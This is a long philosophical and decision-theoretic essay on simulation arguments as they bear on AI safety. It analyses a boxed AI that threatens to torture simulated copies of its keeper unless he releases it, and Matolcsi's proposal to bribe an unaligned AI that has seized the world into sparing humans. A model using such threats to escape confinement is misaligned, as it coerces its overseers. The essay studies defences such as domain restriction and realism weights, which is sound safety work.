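An example from an online forum shows how a discount can reverse a choice. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she is a simulation, and she knows that someone made the simulation only to coerce the real agent into giving in. If she is real, giving in loses her 10 and holding out gains her 50. If she is simulated, giving in gains her 10 and holding out loses her 100. Without a discount, the expected value of giving in is

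0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0,

and the expected value of holding out is

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25.

She should give in. But multiplying the simulated outcomes by 0.001 reduces the gain of 10 to 0.01 and the loss of 100 to 0.1. Giving in is then worth −4.995 and holding out is worth 24.95, so she should hold out. The commenter who made up these numbers admits they are arbitrary. They are also quite favourable to the discount, since any r below about 0.55 would have been enough to make holding out the better choice.

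For the 1,000 keepers, refusing has an expected loss of 9.99r, while releasing the AI still has an expected loss of 5. The keeper should refuse if r is less than 5/9.99, or about 0.5. So a keeper who thinks simulated pain matters about half as much as real pain is on the borderline. At r = 0.001, refusing looks like the easy choice.

But the AI can make more copies. With N copies, the keeper's credence that he is a copy is N/(N + 1), and his credence that he is the original is 1/(N + 1). He should refuse only if

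10r × N/(N + 1) < 5,000 × 1/(N + 1),

which simplifies to N < 500/r. When r is 1, the AI needs more than 500 copies, which is why 999 were enough. When r is 0.001, it needs more than 500,000. Armstrong's AI threatens to make several million, and if it doubled the loss to each copy, it would need only half as many.

A discount therefore forces the AI to simulate more copies, but some number of copies will always be enough to make the threat work unless the discount factor r is 0. In practice a small r might still block the threat, because the AI's computer can simulate only a limited number of brains. The keeper would then be relying on the limits of the hardware, and would have to know what they were.

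An agent could care a little about simulated people without letting the AI strengthen its threat by simulating more of them. The agent would compare outcomes by what happens in base reality first, and consider the simulations only to break a tie. No number of tortured copies would then outweigh even a tiny chance of releasing the AI.

Standard expected utility theory doesn't allow this ranking, because ordinary numbers can't represent it. Enough copies of any positive number, however small, will exceed any other number. A more practical problem is that exact ties hardly ever occur. Almost anything a person does makes some outcome in base reality very slightly more or less likely, and on this ranking the slightest difference there decides the choice. He would therefore almost never act on his concern for simulated people, even though it would be sincere.

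### Why it no longer matters whether he is a copy

The most common objection to domain restriction is that the keeper can't use it, because even if he has decided to ignore simulations, he doesn't know whether he is in one and so can't tell what to ignore.

He doesn't have to know whether he is the original. Let *p* be his credence that he is. If only base reality counts, refusing has an expected loss of 0 and releasing the AI has an expected loss of 5,000*p*. Refusing is better whenever *p* is greater than zero, however small. If *p* were exactly zero, he would be certain that his choice affected nothing he valued, so he would still expect to lose nothing by refusing.

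Dave could reach the same conclusion without any probabilities. Refusing is better than releasing the AI if he is the original, and just as good if he is a copy. So when the AI asks how certain he is that he's outside the box, Dave can answer that he's almost certain he's inside it and still switch the AI off.

The disputes about self-locating credence therefore don't affect the choice of a keeper who doesn't care about simulations. His choice is the same whether or not he accepts Elga's proof of equal credence or applies the self-indication assumption. He can also agree with Weatherson that the chance of being a copy has no definite value, provided that no probability in his range puts the chance of being the original at zero. The disputes do matter to a keeper who counts a copy's pain, because they affect how much of it he should expect.

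It is possible to put this more generally. Let k be the utility he gets if he is a copy, which is the same whatever he does. The expected utility of an act is then

p × (its utility if he is the original) + (1 − p) × k.

The second term is the same for both acts, so it can't affect which is better. The keeper therefore makes the choice he would make if he were certain that he was the original, even though he isn't. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the term *effective disbelief* for similar behaviour in agents that pursue rewards, where an agent acts as if a particular event could never happen.

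### When a copy's choice reaches the real world

The keeper can ignore the possibility that he is a copy only because a copy's choice has no effect on base reality. In Newcomb's problem, a copy's choice may affect base reality. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take both or only the opaque one. A powerful predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

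Causal decision theory, which recommends the act whose effects have the highest expected utility, normally tells her to take both boxes. The million is either there or not, and taking both gets her an extra $1,000 either way. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, discuss a reason it might not. The predictor might have made its prediction by simulating her, and she might be the simulation. In that case, her choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real box.

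If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, then taking only the opaque box is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Suppose this agent's utility function counts only money in base reality. Her best choice still depends on her credence that she is a simulation. She should leave the $1,000 behind if that credence is above 1 in 1,001 and take both boxes if it is lower.

Cooper and colleagues also describe a predictor that is right only 75% of the time, because it tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate her or to fill the box at random. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in being a simulation should then be a quarter or a third. The gain from taking only the opaque box is about $249,000 if it is a quarter and about $333,000 if it is a third. She should take only the opaque box in either case, but with different amounts of money in the boxes, the right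 choice could depend on which credence is correct.

This example also shows how domain restriction differs from a cruder rule, under which a keeper acts as if he couldn't be a copy, or gives the same utility to every outcome in which he is one. The cruder rule gives the right answer against the boxed AI, but in Newcomb's problem it would lead him to take both boxes, even if he was probably the simulation and cared only about the real money. Domain restriction avoids this because an agent who discovers that she is a copy still cares about base reality and will do what she can for it.

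A selfish agent has the opposite problem. If she is the simulation, she has no reason to care about the million, because it goes to the real agent. The calculation that favours taking one box assumes that a simulated agent cares about the real one's money.

It would be worrying if the boxed AI could give the copies of its keeper influence over base reality. The most obvious way for a copy to have that influence is by teaching the AI something. If the AI tests its threat on copies before using it on the original, a copy who gives in shows the AI that the threat works. But that gives a keeper who values only base reality another reason to refuse.

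### But a copy would suffer

Some people will object that Dave's pain would matter to him even if he were simulated. If he refuses and turns out to be a copy, the AI will torture him, and it will feel exactly as it would have felt in base reality. Knowing that it is happening on a computer won't comfort him. If he knows this in advance, and knows that he is very probably a copy, it is hard to see how he can leave it out of his calculations.

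Domain restriction doesn't imply that the pain won't hurt. A utility function represents what an agent prefers when he chooses, and people often choose something they know will hurt because they want something else more. The restricted keeper is strange because he gives his own possible pain no weight, whereas most people would give it some weight and then decide that something else mattered more.

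Perhaps the objection is that Dave would care about the pain, and not just feel it. If he already cares about it when he makes his choice, his utility function is one of the unrestricted ones in the table, and he may well be right to release the AI. But then he isn't the kind of keeper the defence describes. A counterexample to domain restriction would have to be a keeper who values only base reality and would still do better, by his own values, to release the AI. This model has no such keeper, because releasing the AI can't gain him anything he values.

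The keeper might change his mind once the torture starts, but by then it makes no difference to the world outside. The original made his choice when the copies made theirs, so if a copy gives in after a day and pulls the lever, the AI is still in its box. The keeper's values only have to hold for the few minutes while he decides, not for the thousand years afterwards. This helps, although the AI will be trying hardest to frighten him during those minutes.

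A keeper who says he doesn't care about simulations may mean that he doubts simulated people feel anything. That is a belief, and he could change it without changing his values. If he is completely sure of it, the threat fails, because he knows he has feelings and so concludes that he isn't simulated. If he is only fairly sure, he has to allow some chance that he is a copy who can suffer, which makes him as vulnerable to the threat as anyone else who cares about his own pain. The AI might also argue him out of his belief. Domain restriction would protect him even if the AI convinced him that every copy was conscious.

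### Could anyone have these values?

The defence works for a keeper who values only base reality, but there may be no such people. People are at least partly selfish, and the identity threat relies on selfishness. In the LessWrong post *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent. Agents designed in these ways would respond differently to a boxed AI's threat.

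One design gives the agent a utility function that depends only on its perceptions, so it wants pleasant experiences regardless of what causes them. It can't restrict its concern to base reality because its utility function has no input for whether an experience is simulated. A keeper with this utility function has the same perceptions as his copies when he hears the threat, and he will fear the perceptions that may come next. He should release the AI for the same reason that Dr. Evil should surrender.

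In another design, the agent's utility function initially includes everyone, but each time he observes something, he stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Most people never see the inside of the keeper's room, so he stops caring about them. He still cares about his copies because so far they have observed everything he has. When the AI makes its threat, this agent cares about exactly 1,000 people, and in our model he should release the AI. If the torture begins, the copies' experiences diverge from his, and he and the copies stop caring about one another.

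The remaining design has a fixed utility function that includes a detailed description of the agent from the start. If the description fits only the original, perhaps because it includes his birth in base reality, then every copy wants things to go well for the original. A copy would notice that the description didn't fit him and would accept torture to keep the real Dave safe from a freed AI. This agent is entirely selfish in one sense, but he should still refuse to free the AI. The ordinary selfish keeper is vulnerable because he cares about "me", a word that refers to a different person each time he is copied.

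Dai thinks this design can't be how human selfishness began, since nobody is born with a description of himself in his brain. A commenter under the post replies that a brain wouldn't need a description, because it could point at itself. The commenter compares this to a file offset, a number that gives the location of data in a computer's storage. The same number refers to different data on another computer. If human selfishness works like this, a simulated copy of Dave's brain will point at the simulated Dave, so each copy will fear for himself.

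An example from another comment shows an odd consequence of pointing. Suppose an egoist is about to be copied, and afterwards one of the two will choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist would want the chooser to give two units to the other, because he might be either of them. After the copying, the chooser is also an egoist, so he takes the one unit for himself. He has the same character as before and has learned nothing surprising, but he now wants something different.

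These designs are all selfish, but people also want things that have nothing to do with their own experience. Another commenter says he could care about the number of ducks in a pond near where he grew up, even though he can't see it. He means the actual number, since if he only wanted to believe there were many ducks, he could take drugs. This is at least the right sort of preference for domain restriction, because it concerns something outside his own head. But it isn't clear what would happen to it if he were a copy. He might still want there to be ducks in the real pond that his memories come from, or he might care about a simulated pond instead.

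A real keeper probably cares a good deal about what happens in base reality, but also has some ordinary fear of pain, which he would feel wherever he was. If that fear has a weight of *w*, the prospect of his own torture as a copy counts as a loss of 10*w*, while the damage to base reality counts in full. The calculation is then the same as for the simulation discount, with *w* in place of *r*, and he should refuse only if there are fewer than 500/*w* copies. If the AI makes five million copies, he should refuse only if his fear of being tortured for a thousand years has less than a ten-thousandth of its normal weight.

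## Which simulation arguments still work on an agent that values only base reality?

If Dave values only base reality, he can ignore the AI's threat to torture his copies, because the torture happens inside a simulation. But a threat or a bribe can also involve events in base reality, and domain restriction doesn't protect him against that.

### Threats against real people

Suppose Dave tells the AI that he doesn't care about simulations, and the AI changes its threat. It says it will eventually get out anyway, through another keeper or a fault in the box, and will then take revenge on real people if Dave refuses now.

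Let q be the probability that the AI escapes later if Dave refuses, and H the extra harm it would then do. If Dave is the original, refusing has an expected loss of q × (5,000 + H), while releasing the AI loses 5,000 for certain. He should refuse only if

q × (5,000 + H) < 5,000.

If q is 10%, he should refuse as long as H is below 45,000. To change his mind, the AI has to threaten revenge nine times as bad as the harm its release would do anyway, and Dave has to believe it would bother to carry out the threat once free. Any prisoner could threaten a guard this way, and Dave's credence that he is a copy doesn't affect whether he should refuse, because a copy's choice changes nothing outside the simulation.

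The AI can bring the copies back into it by making their choices matter in base reality. Say it promises that, if it ever escapes, it will inflict a loss of h on real people for each copy who refused. A copy who cares about base reality now has something to lose by refusing, so the keeper again needs to know how likely he is to be a copy. With 999 copies and q still at 10%, refusing has an expected loss of

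0.001 × 0.1 × 5,000 + 0.999 × 0.1 × h,

and releasing the AI has an expected loss of 5. The AI needs h to be a little over 45. Multiplied by 999 copies, that comes to 45,000, the same total harm as before, so the AI gains nothing by dividing its threat among the copies.

A boxed AI controls nothing in base reality and can only promise what it would do after escaping. Simulators who already control a large part of base reality are in a much stronger position.

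### Ten real planets

In the best-developed argument of this kind, humans run the simulations and an AI has to wonder whether it is in one. The AI is *unaligned*, meaning its goals are not the ones its builders intended. It has taken over the world and has no use for the people in it.

Rolf Nelson suggested on a message board in 2007 that simulations might give such an AI a reason to spare humanity. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* briefly discusses the idea as "anthropic capture". The example in which a simulation discount of 0.001 reversed an agent's choice comes from a discussion of Nelson's proposal. An AI that values only base reality can ignore simulators who reward or punish it only inside the simulation, for the same reason that Dave can ignore his.

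In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) puts the reward outside the simulation. He imagines that humanity eventually builds a superintelligence that shares its goals. Humanity then spreads across much of the universe and spends a small part of its wealth simulating many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over a planet.

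When an AI takes over one of these simulated societies, the simulators watch what it does. To earn ten planets in the simulators' own world, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it the planets. If it harms the humans instead, the simulators stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on.

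The AI has to rewrite its code before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, and before it becomes clever enough to tell. An AI in base reality will probably work out eventually that nobody is simulating it, for instance after it has colonised more space than anyone would bother to simulate. By then it will have made itself unable to harm the humans.

Consider an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and suppose that only real paperclips count. Let c be its credence that it is in one of these simulations. If it is, sparing the humans gains it ten real planets to turn into paperclips. If it is in base reality, sparing them costs it one planet. The expected gain, in planets, is

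10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1.

If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be in a simulation or in base reality, it gains 4.5 planets on average by accepting the offer. It should accept whenever its credence that it is in a simulation is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it is in a simulation, the planet it gives up there has no value to it.

This AI fits the definition of domain restriction exactly, but the offer still affects its decision. Unlike Dave, it can't ignore the possibility that it is a copy, because if it is simulated, it gets ten real planets for sparing the humans and none for harming them.

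As in Newcomb's problem, an AI that acted as if it couldn't be simulated would be making a mistake by its own values, because it would turn down the real planets even at a credence above 1/11.

Matolcsi proposes a different offer to an AI that mainly wants to survive. If it hands power to a successor that shares human goals, the simulators guarantee its survival. If it only spares the humans, its chance is 50%, and if it harms them needlessly, at most 25%. This could work on an AI that, like Dr. Evil, wants to survive wherever it is, but not on one that cares only about the survival of the original in base reality. Matolcsi came to agree with commenters that this version would probably fail, partly because other simulators could make demands of the same AI.

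He admits that even the ten-planet offer wouldn't save everyone. An AI that is still fighting for control will kill people if doing so improves its chances, since a whole universe is worth far more to it than ten planets. It might also not take simulation arguments seriously.

### Does the number of simulations matter?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that humans can't trick a superintelligence into submission with simulation arguments. He objected to the new proposal in the comments, at first because he thought the humans wanted the AI to give up the universe. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that they were asking for only one planet, and Soares edited his comment to concede that giving up one planet would be worthwhile for the AI.

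Soares still held that the number of simulations is irrelevant. Suppose humanity survives in only a billionth of reality and simulates the AI a trillion times there. The simulated instances would outnumber the real ones by 1,000 to 1. He argues that this ratio doesn't matter to an AI that cares about the outer world, because it chooses between policies by how much of reality each would let it turn into whatever it wants.

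On the ten-planet offer, the two ways of reasoning give the same answer. Let w be the share of worlds in which humans succeed, and N the number of simulations they run in each. An AI that counts instances puts the odds of being simulated at wN to 1 − w, so it should accept if

10wN > 1 − w.

For an AI that adds up planets across all the worlds, sparing humans gains 10N planets in each world where humans succeed and loses one in each world where they fail, which leads to the same inequality. If the simulators ran ten times as many simulations and gave one planet instead of ten for each, nothing would change, because only the total number of planets given matters.

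Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that maximises expected utility. He would still rather run a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each than one with a reward of ten million planets, because the first AI to take over might not reason so consistently and might be swayed by the thought that it is probably simulated. Splitting the reward also takes almost no extra resources.

Lucius Bushnaq replied to Matolcsi that the AI could run simulations too. After taking over the universe, it could simulate its younger self many times, without rewarding the copies for sparing anyone. If it ran enough of these simulations, a young AI would think it was almost certainly not in a simulation run by humans.

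This might work on an AI that went by the odds alone, but it shouldn't affect one that values only base reality. Suppose the young AI gives a credence of 1% to being in base reality, 1% to being in a simulation run by humans and 98% to being in one run by an AI. Its choice makes no difference outside the AI's simulations, so that 98% drops out. Sparing the humans still has an expected gain of

0.01 × 10 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.09 planets.

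Bushnaq himself doubts that the number of simulations would matter to an AI with a good decision theory. To change its mind, rival simulators would have to offer it something in base reality too. Matolcsi thinks they would struggle to outbid humans for the Earth, because some humans would give up far more than a planet to save it.

Soares has a separate answer for an AI that cares about its own experiences and gives more weight to those that more of its instances have. The number of simulations does matter to this AI, but the simulators are creating instances of it to change its behaviour, and it would have been better off if they had never started. Soares classes this as a threat, which a sane agent would ignore. Matolcsi replies that he isn't threatening anybody. His offer is meant for AIs that want things like paperclips, he never proposes to destroy any paperclips, and even an AI that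 refuses may get a server to live on.

Who is right seems to depend on whether the AI cares about the total or the average of its experiences. If it wants the most total good experience, an extra life on a comfortable server is a gain. If it wants its average instance to do well, the simulators make it worse off by creating a trillion instances confined to servers, because those instances lower the average.

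Simulators may be able to influence some AIs without giving them anything in base reality. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes an oracle, an AI built only to predict what it will observe after each possible decision. The oracle believes that it is in a simulation and that the people who consult it don't exist, so its advice can serve whoever is most likely to be simulating it. It has no goals in base reality, so the simulators need only control what it sees. The wider question of whether reward-seeking AIs will respond to distant incentives was still open in February 2026, when a LessWrong post that links to Matolcsi's discussed it.

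### Could the survivors afford it?

Whether successful civilisations can make this offer depends on their resources relative to the number of failures they must cover. By the inequality above, each successful world must give up more than (1 − w)/w planets in total. If humans succeed in one world in a thousand, the threshold is 999 planets, a tiny fraction of what a civilisation spread across many galaxies would have.

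Soares thinks w may be far smaller than this. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which chance events split the world into branches and less likely branches carry less weight. If someone gives humanity a 20% chance of success because he doesn't know how hard the problem is, that doesn't mean humanity succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from today. If the problem is much too hard for us, almost all of them fail. If success required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, w would be about 1 in 4 × 10²². Soares says the survivors would then struggle to buy the failed branches a single star, even if they spent everything they had.

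Matolcsi asks why the branches have to start from today. A civilisation that split off from ours 200 years ago could reward an AI just as well. It would only have to resemble ours closely enough for the AI to treat his post as evidence that someone there would make a similar offer. Soares answers that looking further back adds failed civilisations as well as surviving ones, so the survivors have many more to rescue.

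Matolcsi and Greenblatt also argued that such a tiny share was hard to reconcile with Soares's decision to work on AI safety. Small chance events affect who is born, so a little quantum luck a few decades ago could have produced another researcher as good as Soares. If one researcher lowers the risk of an AI takeover by even one part in ten billion, 75 lucky coincidences ought to lower it by at least that much. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences could change a great deal if they began fifty years ago. He said he had meant 75 as the point at which a star becomes unaffordable, not as an estimate. But he still guessed that saving a doomed Earth starting from now would take more than 75.

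A success rate of one world in ten billion would still be a problem, because sparing the humans may make the AI lose much more than a planet. The fastest way to colonise space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would make it uninhabitable, so sparing the humans could delay the AI. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that a year's delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. To cover that loss, each successful civilisation would have to give up about one five-millionth of its universe if humans succeed in one world in a thousand, but two universes if they succeed in one in ten billion.

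The survivors would also have to be willing to keep the promise. Wei Dai doubts that anything we do today could bind them once they are safe. He compares the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thinks the adult might keep a vow that cost him only a hundred-millionth of his fortune. Dai replies that this share could matter much more to people in the future, who may always have a good use for more resources.

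Another commenter points out that the young AI won't know whether the survivors will pay, and suggests that it would give them a 50% chance. For an AI that thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, this lowers the expected gain from 4.5 planets to

0.5 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.

It should still accept. If it thought payment less likely than one in ten, the simulators would have to offer more.

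### Which AI should they simulate?

Survivors with enough resources to reward an AI may not know which AI they need to influence. One unaligned AI might want paperclips, and another might want giant gold obelisks. Soares argued that the survivors would have trouble working out which AI had killed their counterparts in other branches. If describing an AI and its history took 100 bits of information, there would be about 10³⁰ possibilities. At ten planets each, nobody would have enough resources to simulate them all.

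Soares put this in terms of entropy, which here measures the simulators' uncertainty about which AI to simulate. If they are choosing among 2ᵐ equally plausible AIs, each simulation has a 2⁻ᵐ chance of containing this particular one. So an AI should be almost certain that it is in base reality unless the simulators run an enormous number of simulations.

He compared the problem to gas that was squeezed into the corner of a chamber long ago and has since spread out. You can easily write down a plausible arrangement of the particles today. But if you ran the physics backwards from that arrangement, the gas would almost certainly not return to the corner, so it couldn't have reached that arrangement from there. Simulators could likewise invent any number of plausible histories, but physics would produce hardly any of them.

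Matolcsi replied that the simulated AI doesn't have to match the real one. Suppose there are only two AIs, one wanting paperclips and the other corkscrews. One is in base reality and the other is in a simulation run by aliens, but neither can tell which it is. Both know that the simulated one will get ten real planets if it gives up a simulated planet. Both should give up a planet, even though the aliens have never heard of the one in base reality. Soares thought it was cheating to tell the AIs that there were only two of them, as if both were equally likely to exist.

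Matolcsi's more general answer is that the AI, like the simulators, can't tell whether its world is one that physics would really produce, so the factor of 2⁻ᵐ applies whether or not the AI is simulated, and cancels out. Suppose that evolved life succeeds in aligning its AI in half of all worlds, and that each success leads to two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should be 2/3 confident that it is simulated. If it then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8, that the local species has two eyes and that its creator is called Sam Altman, it should stay at 2/3, because these details are equally unlikely in a simulation and in base reality. At that credence, the ten-planet offer is worth about 6.3 planets.

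The commenter dxu objected that an ideal reasoner would prefer the simpler explanation, that it is in base reality. Describing a simulated AI requires describing a universe, finding a civilisation in it and then finding the right simulation, which takes more information than finding an AI in base reality. Matolcsi answered that pointing to the planet with the server takes no more information than pointing to the Earth. Soares said that this would be true only if the simulators could run just one simulation.

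Matolcsi then proposed a $100 bet, to be settled by judges, but Soares changed his mind while they were drafting the terms. He accepted that simulators might not have to guess. They could look for an alien species in their own part of the universe that was about to launch an unaligned AI, hide from it and use that AI as their sample. He also accepted that the offer could work even if they did have to guess, provided the simulations were convincing and the simulated AIs' values didn't differ predictably from those of real ones. Unaligned AIs as a group would then control more of reality by accepting.

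Dxu thought Soares had conceded too much. He argued that most of the histories simulators might invent never occur anywhere, so an ideal reasoner could sometimes recognise its own history as one that only physics would produce. Soares agreed that it might be hard to fool a superintelligence with an invented history, but he thought this no longer mattered if simulators could use real aliens.

He also drew a conclusion from the alien case that Matolcsi had not. Suppose the simulators plan to hide until the AI leaves one star to its makers, and then give it two. They could get the same result, without anyone having to wonder whether they are in a simulation, by introducing themselves, buying the makers from the AI for one star and giving the makers another. An AI that values only base reality would therefore have a reason to keep its makers, or at least copies of their minds, in case someone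 wanted to buy them.

Soares expects this to lead to strange outcomes rather than nice ones, because some aliens would buy humans for their own purposes. Matolcsi would still run simulations as well. An AI might eventually discover that no friendly aliens are within reach, and it would then need another reason to think that sparing its makers would benefit it.

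## What does it cost to disregard simulations, and can it be justified?

An agent that disregards simulations will make mistakes if it lives in one. Armstrong encountered this problem while trying to design an AI that simulators couldn't influence. Disregarding simulations may also wrong the people in them, if simulated people matter as much as anyone else.

### A weight for realism

*Acausal trade barriers* is one of several posts on new ways of controlling AI that came out of a retreat Armstrong took, sponsored by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is about stopping an AI from taking part in acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate still cooperate because each can work out what the other would do.

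In the example, Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. Each agent can make either one of the item it wants or ten of the item the other wants. They reason identically, so they expect to make the same choice, and each does better if both make ten items for the other. Armstrong breaks up this cooperation by subtracting from Clippy's utility the number of paperclips expected if Clippy had never been switched on. Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is on, so it would have made the ten paperclips anyway, and they now add nothing to Clippy's utility. A paperclip that Clippy makes itself still adds one. If Armstrong changes Stapley's utility in the same way, both agents stop cooperating.

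This doesn't work if the agent might be in a simulation. Simulators know whether they have switched the agent on, and they can reward or punish it accordingly. An AI in base reality might therefore start doing what it thinks its simulators would want, even though it has none. The boxed AI tries to make Dave behave the same way.

Armstrong proposes writing physics into the AI's utility function. The AI would value human flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics, will last for trillions of years, and has certain limits on how fast information moves and how causality works. A simulation of Dave's room would fail this test even if Dave couldn't tell, because the test applies to the universe itself and not to how it looks from inside. A simulation detailed enough to pass would be indistinguishable from the real world, and Armstrong accepts that the people in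 it would be real moral subjects. The AI would therefore disregard less under his proposal than under domain restriction.

If utility is simply constant wherever the laws of physics fail, the AI will ignore every miracle. Even if the voice of God boomed out of all the electrons in the universe, the AI would put it down to an unlikely quantum fluke. To avoid this, Armstrong suggests multiplying utility by a *realism weight* r(w), where w is the world the AI is in. The weight is close to 1 for a plausible world and much lower for one that is miraculous or clearly simulated. (The simulation discount is the special case in which every simulation gets the same weight.)

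### Why the weight works like a changed prior

As long as nothing the AI does can change r(w), the weight has the same effect as changing the AI's *prior*, the probabilities it starts with before it sees any evidence. Let P(w) be the AI's probability for world w, and let U(w, a) be the utility of doing act a in that world. The weighted expected utility of a is the sum over all worlds

Σ P(w) r(w) U(w, a).

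Now let Z be the sum of P(w) r(w) over all worlds, and define a new set of probabilities Q(w) = P(w) r(w) / Z. These add up to 1, and the weighted expected utility becomes

Z × Σ Q(w) U(w, a).

Z is the same positive number for every act, so it can't affect which act is best. The AI therefore makes the same choices as an AI that has no realism weight but believes Q instead of P. This remains true after new evidence, because the evidence multiplies the ratio of any two worlds' probabilities by the same factor in P and in Q.

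For the thousand keepers, w has to stand for a keeper's own surroundings, since the original and the copies all belong to the same complete history. Suppose the weight is 1 for the real room and 0.001 for each simulated one. The keeper's credence of 0.001 that he is the original then stays the same, while his credence of 0.999 that he is a copy shrinks to 0.000999. Dividing each weighted credence by their sum gives about 0.5, so he acts as if he were equally likely to be the original or a copy, even though he believes he is almost certainly a copy. Someone who saw only his choices couldn't tell whether he had unusual values or unusual beliefs.

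The equivalence fails if the AI can change the weight. Suppose its world is full of miracles and has a weight of 0.001, so that a utility of 100 counts as 0.1. If the AI could stop the miracles and raise the weight to 1, it would gain 99.9 without improving anyone's life. If its utility were −100, it would gain by faking more miracles. No change in its prior would give it a reason to do either.

Armstrong adds that all the realistic worlds together should start out much more probable than all the simulated ones together, and that ordinary events shouldn't shift the ratio much. A fixed weight can't guarantee this against a boxed AI, which can always run more copies. He also thinks it helps if utility has an upper limit that the AI can easily get close to, since simulators could otherwise make up for a low weight by promising something enormous. If utility runs from 0 to 100 and the weight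 is 0.001, simulators can never offer the AI more than the equivalent of 0.1.

He admits that every solution has a drawback. Any solution has to stop the AI from acting as though it were in a simulation, so if we and the AI are in one, we suffer from its mistakes.

The weight can also cost the AI something in base reality, which domain restriction doesn't. An AI that values only real planets should accept Matolcsi's ten-planet offer if it thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real. With a realism weight of 0.001, the ten planets count as only 0.01 of a planet, because the AI receives them only if it is simulated, while the one planet it gives up if it is real still counts in full. Accepting is then worth

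0.5 × 0.01 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.495,

so the AI turns the offer down. Armstrong would presumably be content with that, since he wants an AI that doesn't bargain with simulators. But judged by the number of real planets it can expect, the AI has made a mistake.

### When everything is simulated

An AI with a small realism weight can still learn to function in a simulation. Suppose it initially thinks it is equally likely to be in an ordinary world or a simulated one, and gives the simulated one a weight of 0.001. At first it acts as if the odds were 1,000 to 1 against being simulated. If it then sees a miracle that is a million times as likely in the simulation, it acts as if the odds were 1,000 to 1 in favour. Once it is certain that it is simulated, the weight makes no difference, because multiplying every utility by 0.001 doesn't change their order.

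If an agent gives zero weight to what happens in simulations, no amount of evidence that it is in one will make it care about what happens there. If it is certain that it is in a simulation and has no influence over anything outside, it is indifferent among all its acts. Its utility function gives it no reason to eat, or to feed a hungry child rather than push the child into a river.

An agent that is almost certain it is simulated acts very differently from one that is fully certain. If it gives itself one chance in a billion of being in base reality, feeding the child still has a tiny expected benefit, and nothing in the simulation counts against it. So a man who believes he is almost certainly simulated, but cares only about base reality, will still go to work, keep his promises and call an ambulance when somebody collapses. He does what would be best if his surroundings were real, and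 this is usually also best for the simulated people around him.

He goes wrong only when the fact that he is simulated changes what he ought to do. Suppose the simulators announce, truthfully, that they will torture everyone in his city unless he stands up in a restaurant and says a certain word. Saying it will save the city if he is simulated, but he gives simulated people no weight. He considers only the case in which he is real, where saying the word will embarrass him slightly and achieve nothing. So he will keep quiet, even if he is almost certain that the announcement is true.

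There might be no base reality, if every world is a simulation inside another, without end. A utility function that counted only base reality would then have nothing to count, so it would rate every act as equally good. It seems wrong that a discovery in cosmology could have this result, because kidnapping would still be bad for the people kidnapped even if physicists proved that the chain of simulations had no end.

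### Mistaking something real for a simulation

Suppose the original keeper, who knows that he is in base reality, sees people on a screen begging for help. He is 99.9% sure that the AI is simulating them, but they are actually on a video link and will lose 5,000 unless he spends 10 to rescue them. If he values only base reality, he expects the rescue to save 0.001 × 5,000 = 5, which is less than the 10 he would spend, so he does nothing. If he were only 99% sure, he would expect it to save 50 and would go ahead. A keeper who also cared about simulated people would help at either level of confidence, but the AI could then use simulated people to threaten him.

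Being wrong about whether he himself is simulated does less damage. If he thinks he is probably a copy, he discounts both the sacrifice a rescue requires and its benefit, because both matter to him only if he is real. So he will still help people he believes are as real as he is.

The physics test can also fail because the known laws of physics are incomplete. Suppose an AI's instruments detect an effect that contradicts those laws and could destroy a city, a loss of 5,000. The AI assigns a 50% chance to the effect being genuine and a 50% chance to the instruments being faulty. A precaution would prevent the destruction but involve a loss of 10. An AI without a realism weight takes the precaution, because the expected saving is 2,500. But if any world where the effect is genuine gets a weight of 0.001, the AI counts the expected saving as 2.5 and the expected loss from the precaution as about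 5, so it does nothing. Engineers could give slightly surprising physics a higher weight, but they would have to guess in advance which surprises were real.

### Do simulated people count?

How morally bad domain restriction is depends on whether simulated people matter for their own sake. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) make a case that simulated people do, though they offer their propositions very tentatively and don't officially endorse them.

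They begin with *substrate independence*, the thesis that a mind doesn't need a biological brain. On this view, a computer running the right sort of computation could be conscious, and a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be. They add two principles against discrimination. Two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one is made of cells and the other of silicon. The same holds if they differ only in how they came into existence.

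If both principles are right, torturing a copy of Dave is as bad as torturing Dave. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same amount of experience, so a thousand subjective years of torture are just as bad if the AI simulates them in five minutes.

They mention some possible exceptions, such as the philosopher Mary Anne Warren's view that pets and human babies have a higher moral status than their capacities alone would give them, because of their relationships with others. A copy has no relationships with anyone in base reality, so it may have a lower status than Dave. But Warren also thinks that certain psychological capacities alone are enough for moral status, and a copy of Dave has all of his.

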